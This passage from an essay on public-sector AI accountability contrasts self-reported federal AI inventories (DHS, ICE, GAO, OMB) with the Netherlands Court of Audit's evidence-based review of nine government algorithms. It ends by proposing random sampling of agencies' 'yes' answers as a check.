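| Has anyone independent reviewed it? | A colleague in another office read the assessment | Whether the agency acted on the comments |
| Does the agency monitor it? | Staff check 200 random decisions a month, or only count system failures | Whether they would notice wrongful refusals |
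| Has it trained operators? | Everyone completed an online course | Whether reviewers recognise back pay |
| Does it have a fail-safe? | A supervisor can suspend refusals | Whether anyone would use it in time |
| Can people appeal? | The ordinary benefits appeal applies | Whether she would get a decision before losing her home |

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. EconoTimes summarises their complaint as too little detail for the public to judge particular systems. GAO's February finding that the required information was present does not refute this complaint, because an agency can complete every field without publishing any test results.

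OMB could learn more by asking agencies for the number of test cases, the number of errors, the date of the latest re-check and the hit rate. Agencies might object that such figures could help people evade a fraud model or a security system. That would justify withholding some figures, but an overall error rate for résumé screening would be of little help to a dishonest applicant.

In late 2023, GAO compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with federal requirements and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. According to FedScoop, it found most of the inventories incomplete or inaccurate. Checking the entries can correct the list of systems, but finding out how those systems work takes a closer examination.

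### How Dutch auditors examined nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, examined nine algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Its auditors assessed each one against a common set of requirements for governance, data and models, privacy, security and ethics, rather than relying on agencies' answers to a form. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

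The failures were specific enough to fix. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The office responsible for identity data could not itself verify the quality of an algorithm it used to judge passport photographs, because an outside supplier had developed it. Similarly, ICE's Mobile Fortify relies on models that another agency runs and that ICE does not evaluate. Auditors found the Dutch office's problem by asking for evidence it could not supply, which a "yes" answer to a question about monitoring would not have exposed.

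Nine algorithms are too few to estimate compliance across the Dutch government, just as GAO's ten military uses are too few to estimate it across the Pentagon. In 2024, the Court of Audit surveyed 70 public organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Only about 5% were in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they used. Like the American inventories, the survey was weakened by its reliance on self-reporting, although few organisations would have a motive to claim falsely that they had not assessed a system's risks.

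A watchdog could combine the two methods by drawing a random sample of "yes" answers and asking for the evidence behind each. If it checked 50 answers from across the US government and found no adequate evidence for ten, the share of unsupported answers among all "yes" answers would probably be between 10% and 34%. That range is wide, but neither a completed inventory nor a close study of a few chosen systems can provide such an estimate.
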